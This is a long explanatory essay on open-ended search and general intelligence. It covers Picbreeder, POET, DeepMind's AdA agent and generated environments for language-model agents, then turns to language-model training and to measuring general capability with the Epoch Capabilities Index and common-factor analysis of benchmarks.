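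A small neural network drew each image, because breeding images pixel by pixel would have produced only static. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre of the image and returns the pixel's brightness, with other outputs for colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each node of the network applies a simple function. A sine wave creates repetition, and a bell curve creates symmetry because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of its peak. An algorithm called NEAT bred the networks, starting with very small ones and occasionally adding a node or a connection, so the pictures could become more intricate over the generations.

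By the time of Secretan and colleagues' paper, users had published more than 7,000 images, the result of over 140,000 generations of breeding. *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) reports that users reached a recognisable skull in 74 generations, a butterfly in 90 and a car in 106. The skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who selected them were not trying to breed a skull. Users who came to the site wanting a particular kind of image often failed and became frustrated.

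Individual users sometimes had a goal in mind, though the site as a whole had none. The results were also modest by ordinary standards. Secretan and colleagues say that Picbreeder could not match expert artists and designers, and that most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything.

### Picbreeder's images as targets

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the algorithm behind Picbreeder finds images such as the skull more easily when they are its targets. They used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept NEAT and the same kind of network but replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target, based on the brightness of each pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of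 15. The table gives the figures for the original images first, then the number of successful runs and their averages.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean generations as a target | Mean connections as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
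| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

Overall, 26 of the 120 runs succeeded. Picbreeder's users reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images, while each failed run for the skull went through 4.5 million. None of the 20 runs for the Warp, an abstract pattern, succeeded, although a user had bred it in five generations.

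Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the loss of stepping stones. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a search guided by resemblance would have dropped them. A more accurate measure of resemblance would penalise them even more heavily. The single run that reproduced the Eye assembled it piece by piece, through images that looked more and more like it. The successful networks had on average between one and a half and five times as many connections as the originals, which Woolley and Stanley explain by the fact that each small gain in resemblance required a little more structure.

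They also checked that the score was usable. For the Simple image, they gave the search the correct wiring, so it had to find only the strengths of the five connections. Nineteen of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. This fits Clune's view that direct optimisation works when little is left to learn.

One problem with the comparison is that nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed that particular skull. Somebody wins the lottery most weeks, but if you buy 20 tickets with last week's winning numbers, you will almost certainly lose. That doesn't show that you would have done better by not trying to win. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person who tried to breed the skull again from scratch would have virtually no chance. They reply that the site's real achievement was to keep producing interesting images of one kind or another, and that researchers should judge evolutionary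 algorithms by this ability instead of by how reliably they hit a chosen target.

This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim. In the mazes, novelty search reached a goal the researchers had chosen in advance. Picbreeder produced impressive images that nobody had planned, and it could not have produced a particular one on request. General intelligence is somewhere in between, because it is a goal chosen in advance but many different systems would count as reaching it. Looking for it is more like hoping for any recognisable picture than for a skull in particular.

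### Two networks that draw the same skull

The failure to reproduce the skull was also partly due to the search method. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made the same image the target of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. They first rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Then they reset its connections to random values and trained it to give the right output for every pixel. Gradient descent failed on the irregular wiring that NEAT had produced, but with the layered version it produced a skull that looks identical to the original. Whether a goal is deceptive therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal.

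Kumar and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, argue that training a network directly to produce the image still had a drawback, visible only inside the network. Since the input is just a position, they could draw every node's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and the later nodes build on it. The network needs only 24 distinct patterns to produce the skull. In the trained network, the nodes show a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer.

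Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, varying one connection opens and closes the skull's mouth, and varying another makes it wink. The image remains recognisably a skull throughout. In the trained network, changing a connection distorts the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers chose the examples to show both networks at their best, and published the full set so readers can check the selection. They report the same pattern for two other Picbreeder images.

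They call the interior of the trained network fractured because it has separate mechanisms for things that follow one rule, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face. They call it entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent of it. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network to achieve one fixed objective tends to produce such interiors, possibly in the largest models too.

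A test of outputs cannot detect this. Two spreadsheets can calculate the same shop prices even if one keeps the tax rate in a single cell that every formula refers to and the other has the rate typed into each of 400 formulas. An auditor who checks every price will find no difference, but when the tax rate changes, the owner of the second spreadsheet has 400 formulas to correct. Similarly, the two skull networks give practically the same brightness at every pixel, so holding some pixels back from training would not help a tester tell them apart. The networks are equal in skill, in Chollet's sense, but they may differ greatly in how easily they could acquire a new skill.

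To test whether the Picbreeder network learns new images more easily, a tester could train both networks to draw a second face and compare how long they take. Varying single connections is weaker evidence, because networks don't learn by changing one connection at a time. It does show that small changes to the Picbreeder network produce other sensible skulls, which is mostly not true of the trained network. This would plausibly make further learning easier.

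Kumar and colleagues connect this with large models through an analogy in which each pixel position corresponds to a question someone might ask a language model, and the complete picture corresponds to all of the model's answers. But the skull network had only one picture to learn and enough capacity to store the two halves separately, so nothing in its training favoured a more economical solution. A language model's training data includes addition in many different contexts, and one general procedure might well take up less of the model's capacity than thousands of special ones. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and ask what would happen if a network had to learn trillions of skulls. They still worry that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where people most want new ideas.

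The behavioural evidence they give for large models is thin. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets the animal version right. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's. There were only a handful of trials, and the models may simply have seen fewer examples of the cases they failed.

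Studies of models' internals are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a network that learned to play legal moves in Othello. It relied on a large collection of local rules, some tied to particular squares, whereas a person would apply a few general ones. Other researchers have found language models doing arithmetic with a similar mixture of rules of thumb. But a model that uses rules of thumb for one skill will not necessarily be slow to learn the next.

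The hypothesis is also hard to refute by observing a model's behaviour. When a newer model stops making an error, it may have learned one general procedure or enough special ones to cover the case. Kumar and colleagues accept that either is possible and present their paper as the start of a discussion.

### Vision-language models in place of the users

Picbreeder depended on human taste, so a program has to supply that taste if open-ended search is to run without people, as Clune intends. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from a published image or from scratch, selected parents for 20 generations, and then published one image with a title.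 They did six runs of 2,000 sessions for each setting.

They compared the resulting archives with the human one on several measures. Recall is how closely the best-matching image in the archive fits each of 1,824 common nouns. Visual coverage is how widely the images spread out in a space where similar images lie close together. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions that a model wrote for each image. Higher is better on all three.

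| Who made the choices | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

In the default setting, the model produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but its archive was hardly more varied. It published dozens of slight variations on the same few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. When Earle and colleagues let it see more of its own earlier choices, several archives filled with soda cans seen from above. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro and kept producing mushrooms. Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones increased the variety without making the images less recognisable, but replacing larger shares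 made them less recognisable.

The most successful change, as measured, was to give the model a different personality in each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000. One personality liked images that evoke campfire smoke, and another behaved like a child collecting pebbles. These archives came close to the human archive on recall and visual coverage and slightly exceeded it on semantic coverage. But between 10% and 20% of their images were noisy, mostly grey patterns in which a person can't recognise anything. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that aren't there. If so, the captions were varied because the captioning model was detecting different things in the noise. Semantic coverage would then lack construct validity in the setting where the machine appeared to beat people.

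The models also had something of a goal. They were instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, whereas Picbreeder encouraged new users to choose whatever interested them. This may have made the models more cautious. Earle and colleagues compare two lines of published images that both end in a car. The human line goes from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The model's line goes from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then the car. This is only one pair, but it fits the researchers' general impression that people took bigger leaps.

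Earle and colleagues also examined one network, which draws a rather crude skull, by varying its connections as Kumar and colleagues had done. The picture changed smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the picture from the network trained by gradient descent. But none of the changes opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network was better organised than the one trained by gradient descent, but less organised than the one people had bred.

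They consider this promising but point out that their network also came from NEAT. Growing a network from a very small one may produce an orderly interior whether or not the search has a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues have a partial answer, because Woolley and Stanley had used NEAT with fixed targets and ended up with bloated networks. But Woolley and Stanley measured size, and a large network can still be well organised. Separating the two explanations would require varying the connections of networks that NEAT has evolved towards a target. The 25 networks with which Woolley and Stanley reproduced the Simple image and the Crescent would be a natural place to start.

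## POET and AdA: training on tasks that a program generates

Clune left open how his program would choose which environments to keep, but he also helped build a small program that has a rule for this. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the small program invents obstacle courses and trains a simulated walker for each one.

### How POET builds its courses

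The walker is a two-dimensional figure with a body, two legs, and motors at the hips and knees. A small neural network reads its sensors and drives the motors. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with at least 230 points, which requires a reasonably efficient gait. A few numbers describe each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground.

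POET starts with one flat course and a walker controlled by an untrained network. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can mutate that course by making some of the obstacles slightly larger or smaller. It admits the new course only if the old course's walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score suggests that the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher score that it is too easy. POET gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones, much as novelty search does with behaviour, and keeps up to 20 at a time. It doesn't use a final goal to choose courses, but they can still get harder as the walkers improve, because the range from 50 to 300 measures difficulty against the current walkers.

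Meanwhile, every walker practises on its own course. At each step, the training method tries 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards those that scored well. At intervals, POET also tries the walkers on each other's courses, and if one does better on a course than the current walker, it replaces that walker.

In one run, POET produced a better walker for flat ground by training a copy of the original on a new course with small stumps, which few trainers would have thought to try. The original had learned to shuffle along without standing up. The copy kept stumbling on the stumps until it learned to stand and jump, and POET later transferred it back to the flat course. Given 3,000 iterations of training, the upright gait reached 349 points and the shuffling one 309.

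### Training walkers directly on the same courses

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same training method. They allowed up to 16,000 steps, twice as many as an earlier researcher had used in this simulation. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on steep stairs and 19.2 on rough ground with gaps and stumps. POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all five courses.

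The failed walkers had learned to move forward and then stop before a difficult obstacle. A walker with 18 points that reaches a wide gap keeps its points by standing still, but drops to −82 if it jumps and falls. The score is deceptive in Clune's sense, partly because of the penalty for falling. POET's walkers faced the same penalty, but they or their ancestors had practised on easier courses.

Gradual practice alone might therefore have been enough. To test this, Wang and colleagues started walkers on flat ground and made the obstacles a little harder, towards those of a POET course, each time a walker scored 200. These walkers often reached targets in the easiest of three classes, but fell well short of those in the two harder classes. The comparison somewhat favoured POET. The walkers got as many training steps as POET had used along the line of ancestors leading to its solution, but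 POET had also been training up to 19 other walkers at the same time.

POET without transfers is a better control. Three such runs solved no courses in the hardest class, while all three ordinary runs solved some. In the ordinary runs, about half of the attempts to replace a course's walker with a better one from another course succeeded.

The lottery objection to the Picbreeder comparison applies here too, because Wang and colleagues chose their targets from courses that POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. But the hardest class includes every course whose stumps, gaps and roughness all exceed certain limits, and each ordinary run produced at least one course in that class. POET is therefore better evidence than Picbreeder that a search without a final goal can reach the kind of result somebody might have wanted beforehand.

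POET is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each walker is a specialist trained for its own course. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) expect POET to stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every terrain that can be described by the few numbers it uses to define one.

### AdA and the 25 billion tasks

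A single agent that could handle many different tasks would be closer to general intelligence. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained one at DeepMind and described it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They called it AdA, for "adaptive agent". It operates in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), and observes it through a first-person camera.

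In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. AdA has to create it by bringing the right pair of objects together, and combining the wrong pair destroys the ingredients. The rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory does not, so it can use what it found out earlier. The connections in its network stay fixed during a test, so any learning has to happen in memory. XLand therefore comes closer than chess to testing the ability to acquire skills, which is how Chollet defines intelligence.

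XLand's rules allow at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Bauer and colleagues sampled a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most tasks in this pool are too hard or too easy to learn from. Their main selection method keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward AdA gets. Nobody knows the best possible reward for each task, so the program uses the error in AdA's predictions of reward as a stand-in. It counts only errors in the last trial, since AdA may still be exploring in earlier ones. Agents trained on selected tasks did much better than agents trained on random ones. The selected tasks also became more complex over time, although the method doesn't select for complexity directly.

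Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in the training set, and it improved on over 80% of them when given more trials. They also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. AdA's median score rose about as steeply over successive trials as the human median. It failed on a few tasks that people solved, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that rarely occurs in XLand. People failed on some tasks that AdA solved, probably because the controls were difficult.

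The match in speed counts only the minutes spent on the test. Before it, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which at XLand's 30 frames per second is more than a century of play, and the people had handled real objects all their lives. AdA never trained on the 30 test tasks, but Bauer and colleagues used its results on them to choose the settings for their best agent, so the tasks were not a fully independent test. This is a mild form of benchmark targeting, and it may have made AdA look better in the comparison.

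Hughes and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AdA, state that its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks are not rich enough and the network is too small. They expect that with ten times the computing power AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. Bauer and colleagues were more hopeful about the same training. They reported that after about five weeks, including one to train a smaller teacher network, AdA "had not reached convergence", and took this to illustrate the benefits of open-ended learning. Both descriptions can be true if AdA's scores were still rising slowly while it acquired few new kinds of ability. But Hughes and colleagues infer the plateau from the earlier results and do not measure novelty separately.

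Experiments give some support to the explanation in terms of tasks and network size. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on the test tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. In another experiment, simple training tasks limited how much a larger network helped.

### Why learners stall

A richer pool of tasks delays the plateau, but the learner still trains in a world that someone else has fixed. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that any learner confined to a fixed dataset or simulator will eventually run out of things to learn. Letting the learner gather its own data does not solve this by itself, because what it gathers depends on what it already does.

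Their example is an assistant that shops online for its users. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages, and gets better at using them. Eventually it stops visiting other sites, even if they have much better deals.

Suppose the assistant expects to save £5 on an order at Amazon and £4 at a rival shop, where it would actually save £8. It orders from Amazon, saves £5, and retrains on that result. The result matches its estimate for Amazon and adds no information about the rival, so the assistant makes the same choice the next day. More retraining of this kind can't correct the £4 estimate, because the assistant never sees the rival's price.

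Jiang and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that a model with those settings gathers, and L(Z, θ) for its error on data Z. The model is stuck at settings θ* if

θ* = argmin E[L(Z, θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ*).

θ* already gives the lowest expected error on the data it produces, so retraining changes nothing. The model may still be badly wrong about data it never gathers.

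Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, has a standard remedy called exploration. The agent sometimes tries random actions or gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This would occasionally send the assistant to the rival shop. But if the assistant trains in a simulation of today's websites, exploration can at most lead it to the best way of using them, and then it stalls again.

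### A search for tasks with three terms

Jiang and colleagues therefore want the exploration to take place among tasks. A program would search for new tasks m, including new simulated worlds, and pick the one with the highest value of

C(m, π) + α × Σ Δ_D(m, mᵢ) − Σ αₖ × Δ_G(m, mₖ).

C(m, π) is the learning potential of the task for the current agent π. It is high if the agent does not yet fully succeed, can efficiently learn to do better, and would not have to unlearn what other tasks have taught it. The next term rewards diversity, measured as the distance Δ_D from the best tasks found so far. The last term penalises the distance Δ_G from seed tasks that are known to be useful. Jiang and colleagues call closeness to these tasks "grounding". The weight α sets how much diversity counts, and αₖ sets how much each seed task counts.

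For the shopping assistant, the seeds might include booking a train and comparing insurance policies. Guessing random digits would have no learning potential because the digits have no pattern to learn. An endless series of increasingly strange mazes could score well on learning potential and diversity, and only the grounding term would steer the search away from them.

A program can estimate learning potential from the agent's results, as AdA's curriculum did. The grounding term needs human judgement, because people have to decide which tasks are useful and how much each counts. They can also change the seeds and weights during the search. Diversity seems to need less human judgement, though a designer must still choose how to measure the distance between tasks, as Lehman and Stanley had to choose how to describe behaviour.

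Grounding also conflicts with the argument for stepping stones. If the seed tasks had been about heating food, a strong grounding term would have penalised work on radar. Jiang and colleagues recognise this danger, but they leave open how strong the term should be and say they have no specific method for carrying out the search. Hughes and colleagues hope that language models, which have learned much of what people find interesting, can supply some of the missing judgement. The repetitive archives that Earle and colleagues got on Picbreeder suggest that this will be difficult.

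### General within what the generator can express

AdA's training raised its expected reward on tasks from a generator. Dhar and colleagues' basic measure of generality has the same form, with the generator supplying the distribution Q. The curriculum changed how often each task came up, but success on a task still meant collecting reward. AdA is therefore a fair example of direct optimisation for generality. The optimisation worked, and turned a random network into an agent that learned unfamiliar tasks within minutes.

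Like AIQ, AdA is evidence against Clune's expectation that the measure would be sparse, because a generator that makes both easy and hard tasks can give even a poor agent something to improve on. But AdA's success depended on choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and agents trained on random tasks did much worse. Clune would have predicted this, and Bauer and colleagues describe AdA as combining two of the three parts of his programme.

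It is harder to say how general AdA became. The number of tasks overstates their variety because it counts combinations. A padlock with 40 dials also has 10⁴⁰ combinations, but anyone who can turn a dial can enter any of them. XLand is much more varied than a padlock, yet its objects come in only four shapes and three colours, and its goals and rules use four relations, such as "near" and "holds", and their opposites. The hand-written tasks use the same shapes, colours and relations, so although they were outside the training set, they were still within what XLand can express. AdA's failure with the tool suggests that even within that range it struggled with situations the generator rarely produced.

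Jiang and colleagues define generality only by comparison: system A is more general than system B if it reaches an acceptable standard on more tasks and does at least as well as B wherever B reaches that standard. This definition avoids having to weight the tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. On the 30 hand-written tasks, neither AdA nor the human players would count as more general, because each solved some tasks that the other could not. The result also depends on which tasks are included. Jiang and colleagues remark that an agent's ability to do anything in Minecraft is no reason to trust it to drive a car. The same caution applies to AdA outside XLand, where Bauer and colleagues did not test it.

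### Generated environments for language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to generate environments for language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. These agents can take tests that other people designed, so the results can show whether what they learned carries over to tasks that the generator didn't produce.

*Agent World Model* (2026) offers one such test. The researchers generated 1,000 environments covering everyday situations. Each runs on code with a database behind it, so a program can check whether the agent made the required change. They trained agents only in these environments, and the paper reports strong results on three benchmarks for which the agents had no specific training.

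The environments in *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) are much simpler. A program generates articles about fictional worlds from a set of rules, without a language model, and the agent has to search the articles to answer questions that require several linked facts, such as who taught the mayor's sister. Agents trained this way also did better at searching for real information, and on newer benchmarks they often beat agents trained on real-world data. The fictional worlds share no facts with the real one, so the agents can't have picked up the answers during this training and must have learned something about how to search. The number of linked facts per question mattered more for this transfer than other kinds of complexity.

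*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one domain at a time and tested them in the others. The agents clearly improved in the domain they trained in but often got worse elsewhere. How well they kept their other abilities depended on the training domain, and features related to planning explained the differences best. *Agent World Model* may have had more encouraging results because training in a thousand environments leaves less room for habits that only work in one, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

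Generated environments can also distort a test. *AutoEnv* (2025) produced environments for about $4.12 each and tested seven language models on 36 of them. Surprisingly, the models did better in environments that reversed the usual meaning of what they displayed. But when the researchers reversed the display of ordinary environments and left the rules alone, the tasks became harder. They concluded that the generator had probably built the reversed environments to be simpler, so looking only at the averages would have led to the wrong conclusion about the models.

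The successes outside the generated set are also fairly narrow. Training in searching improved searching, and training with software tools improved tool use. The tests used new material but required much the same kind of activity, so they don't show that an agent trained to search would become better at negotiating, for example. These agents were also already language models when the training began, so they could read an article and write a sensible query, whereas AdA had to learn everything it could do from XLand.

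## Language models: broad ability from a fixed training objective

Developers build language models with a much simpler procedure than POET's or AdA's. They train a neural network to predict the next word of existing text. The procedure doesn't generate new tasks or score the network for intelligence, yet the resulting models can translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry.

### Two training steps

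In the first step, developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word). Training then adjusts its connections to make the word that actually follows more probable. The objective function is called the prediction loss, and it is the average over all positions of

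−log p(actual next word).

Suppose there are 50,000 possible words. An untrained network gives each a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so its loss, measured with natural logarithms, is about 10.8. If it learns to give the right word a probability of 1 in 100, the loss falls to 4.6, and at 1 in 4 it is 1.4. The formula stays the same throughout training and does not refer to any particular ability.

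The second step is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution or writing code that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

This history counts against Clune's conclusion that ambitious goals call for open-ended search, because prediction loss is a fixed objective. It also counts against Goertzel and Wigmore's expectation that a simple purpose-built program would beat an unfinished general system on any given test. Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, recalls in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) that next-word prediction on fairly unselected web text overtook specialised models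 at many language tasks. He also mentions that Google released its model Gemini 3 with a table showing it in first place on nineteen varied benchmarks. Google chose the benchmarks, and some developers still offer special versions of their models for programming. But Goertzel and Wigmore's theory implies that nineteen varied tests should have many different winners. They could reply that a language model is only a very large collection of tricks, but they would still have to explain why the same collection wins so often.

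### Prediction loss and the stepping stones in the text

One explanation is that Clune's argument fails for prediction loss because this objective is neither sparse nor deceptive. The loss falls when the network learns that "the" is a common word, again when it learns to make verbs agree with their subjects, and again when it learns the capital of Peru, so even a very poor network has a way to improve. If the objective were deceptive, we would expect further training to reach a dead end at some point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. It examined how capability changed with training computation within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which shared a training recipe. Ten times the computation added about 0.4 units on average, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. However, *AI Cartography*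 (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that gains from size on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is much closer to what Clune criticised. A program that checks only the final answer gives no credit for a near miss. A random network choosing from 50,000 words would produce a particular ten-word answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would be rewarded about as rarely as bacteria would score on an IQ test. But if a model already trained on text solves the same problem once in 20 attempts, 64 attempts will almost always include a success to learn from. Clune allowed for training towards a predefined target at this late stage.

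The other explanation is that the success of language models did depend on an open-ended search, but people had already carried it out. A library contains papers on radar and microwave ovens, as well as the school physics needed to understand both. A network trained on that library doesn't have to discover radar before anyone knows its uses. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about people, who they say make discoveries by "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets", a phrase borrowed from Clune's later writing.

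A thought experiment supports this explanation. If a developer encrypted every book in the library so well that the result looked like random letters, and then trained the same network on it with the same loss, the network could hardly do better than guess. The encrypted library would contain all the same knowledge, but it would have no simple patterns for the network to learn first. So whether prediction loss is sparse depends on the text. Prediction loss works well on ordinary text because people write about easy things as well as hard ones, and learning the easy things helps to predict the hard ones. Clune may therefore still be right that reaching general intelligence from nothing requires an open-ended search, but if so, he was wrong to assume that AI developers would have to run it.

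If people did the searching and models learn from the record of it, models might stop improving where that record ends. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models of the time were not open-ended, meaning roughly that they could not keep producing things that were new to an observer and that the observer could learn from. A model trained on a fixed dataset learns its patterns, and an observer who has learned the same patterns will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. People may not notice this limit, because nobody can remember everything the training text covers, but Hughes and colleagues claimed that it becomes visible on narrower subjects, such as tasks that require planning. They also doubted that more text would solve the problem, because people rarely leave a full record of how they arrived at their ideas.

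A language model's dataset is not really fixed, because developers periodically retrain models on new data, including data from conversations with users. A model can also combine ideas from whatever text it is given, and could in principle do so endlessly if something outside the model checked the results. Reinforcement learning provides such a check during training. The model learns from its own successful attempts, which no person wrote, although people still choose the problems it works on.

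Hughes and colleagues expected the gains from scaling up training on existing data to level off soon. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the leading models have improved faster, by about 0.69 units a year after April 2024 compared with 0.35 before. This doesn't refute the prediction, because all the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The acceleration is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

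*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, still describes many current systems as learning only during training or from the text they are given. A released model on its own is therefore still open to the 2024 objection. The objection is weaker against the whole process in which developers keep setting new problems, checking the answers and retraining the model.

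### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues' scale is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Benchmarks go out of use quickly as models reach full marks, so models released a few years apart have often taken different tests. The index makes them comparable with one equation:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

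Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the expected score is 73% if capability exceeds difficulty by 1, and 88% if it exceeds it by 2. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot.

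For example, suppose model A scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, both with a slope of 1. A's capability is 1 unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scored 73%. B is therefore 2 units more capable than A and should score about 95% on the old benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

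Only the differences between capabilities are meaningful, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues' scale also predicts the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Researchers have estimated this length from different data. Models' capability scores on the scale account for 85% of the variation in its logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because newer models do better on both measures.

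Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result. Choosing benchmarks therefore also means choosing weights, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Epoch AI adds that when developers optimise for particular benchmarks, the index overestimates their models' capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that equations of this kind, which come from human testing, treat whatever ability doesn't explain as random error. But a language model's errors can depend systematically on how a question is worded or on the model's settings, so its estimated capability may change when its ability has not.

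### How much one factor explains

Giving each model a single number makes sense only if one underlying quantity, called a common factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed such a factor in 1904, after observing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

A common way to look for one is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this first component explains

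(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. With r = 0.8, that is 90% for two tests, 84% for five and about 80% for forty. Even if five tests are completely unrelated, the first component explains 20%. The same percentage is therefore more impressive when it comes from many tests.

Burnham found that the first component explained about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data, and that the benchmarks had fairly similar, positive weights in that component. He estimated many missing scores from those of similar models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got a share of 90% from 19 models and only five benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as typical of human test batteries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts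 it at almost 70%.

The pattern also holds beyond the usual benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation in creativity among 83 models across six domains, such as storytelling. The share was 85.5% on tests graded by a language model and 73.6% on tests graded by formula, so grading by a language model may inflate the overall figure a little. *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks like those psychologists give people, and its first component explained only 39% of the variation. But on a smaller set of 12 main scores, it still found only one dimension stronger than expected by chance.

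Some of the common factor reflects progress over time. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both makes the tests seem more closely related. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Krakauer corrected for it by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so progress over time accounts for only a small part of the common factor.

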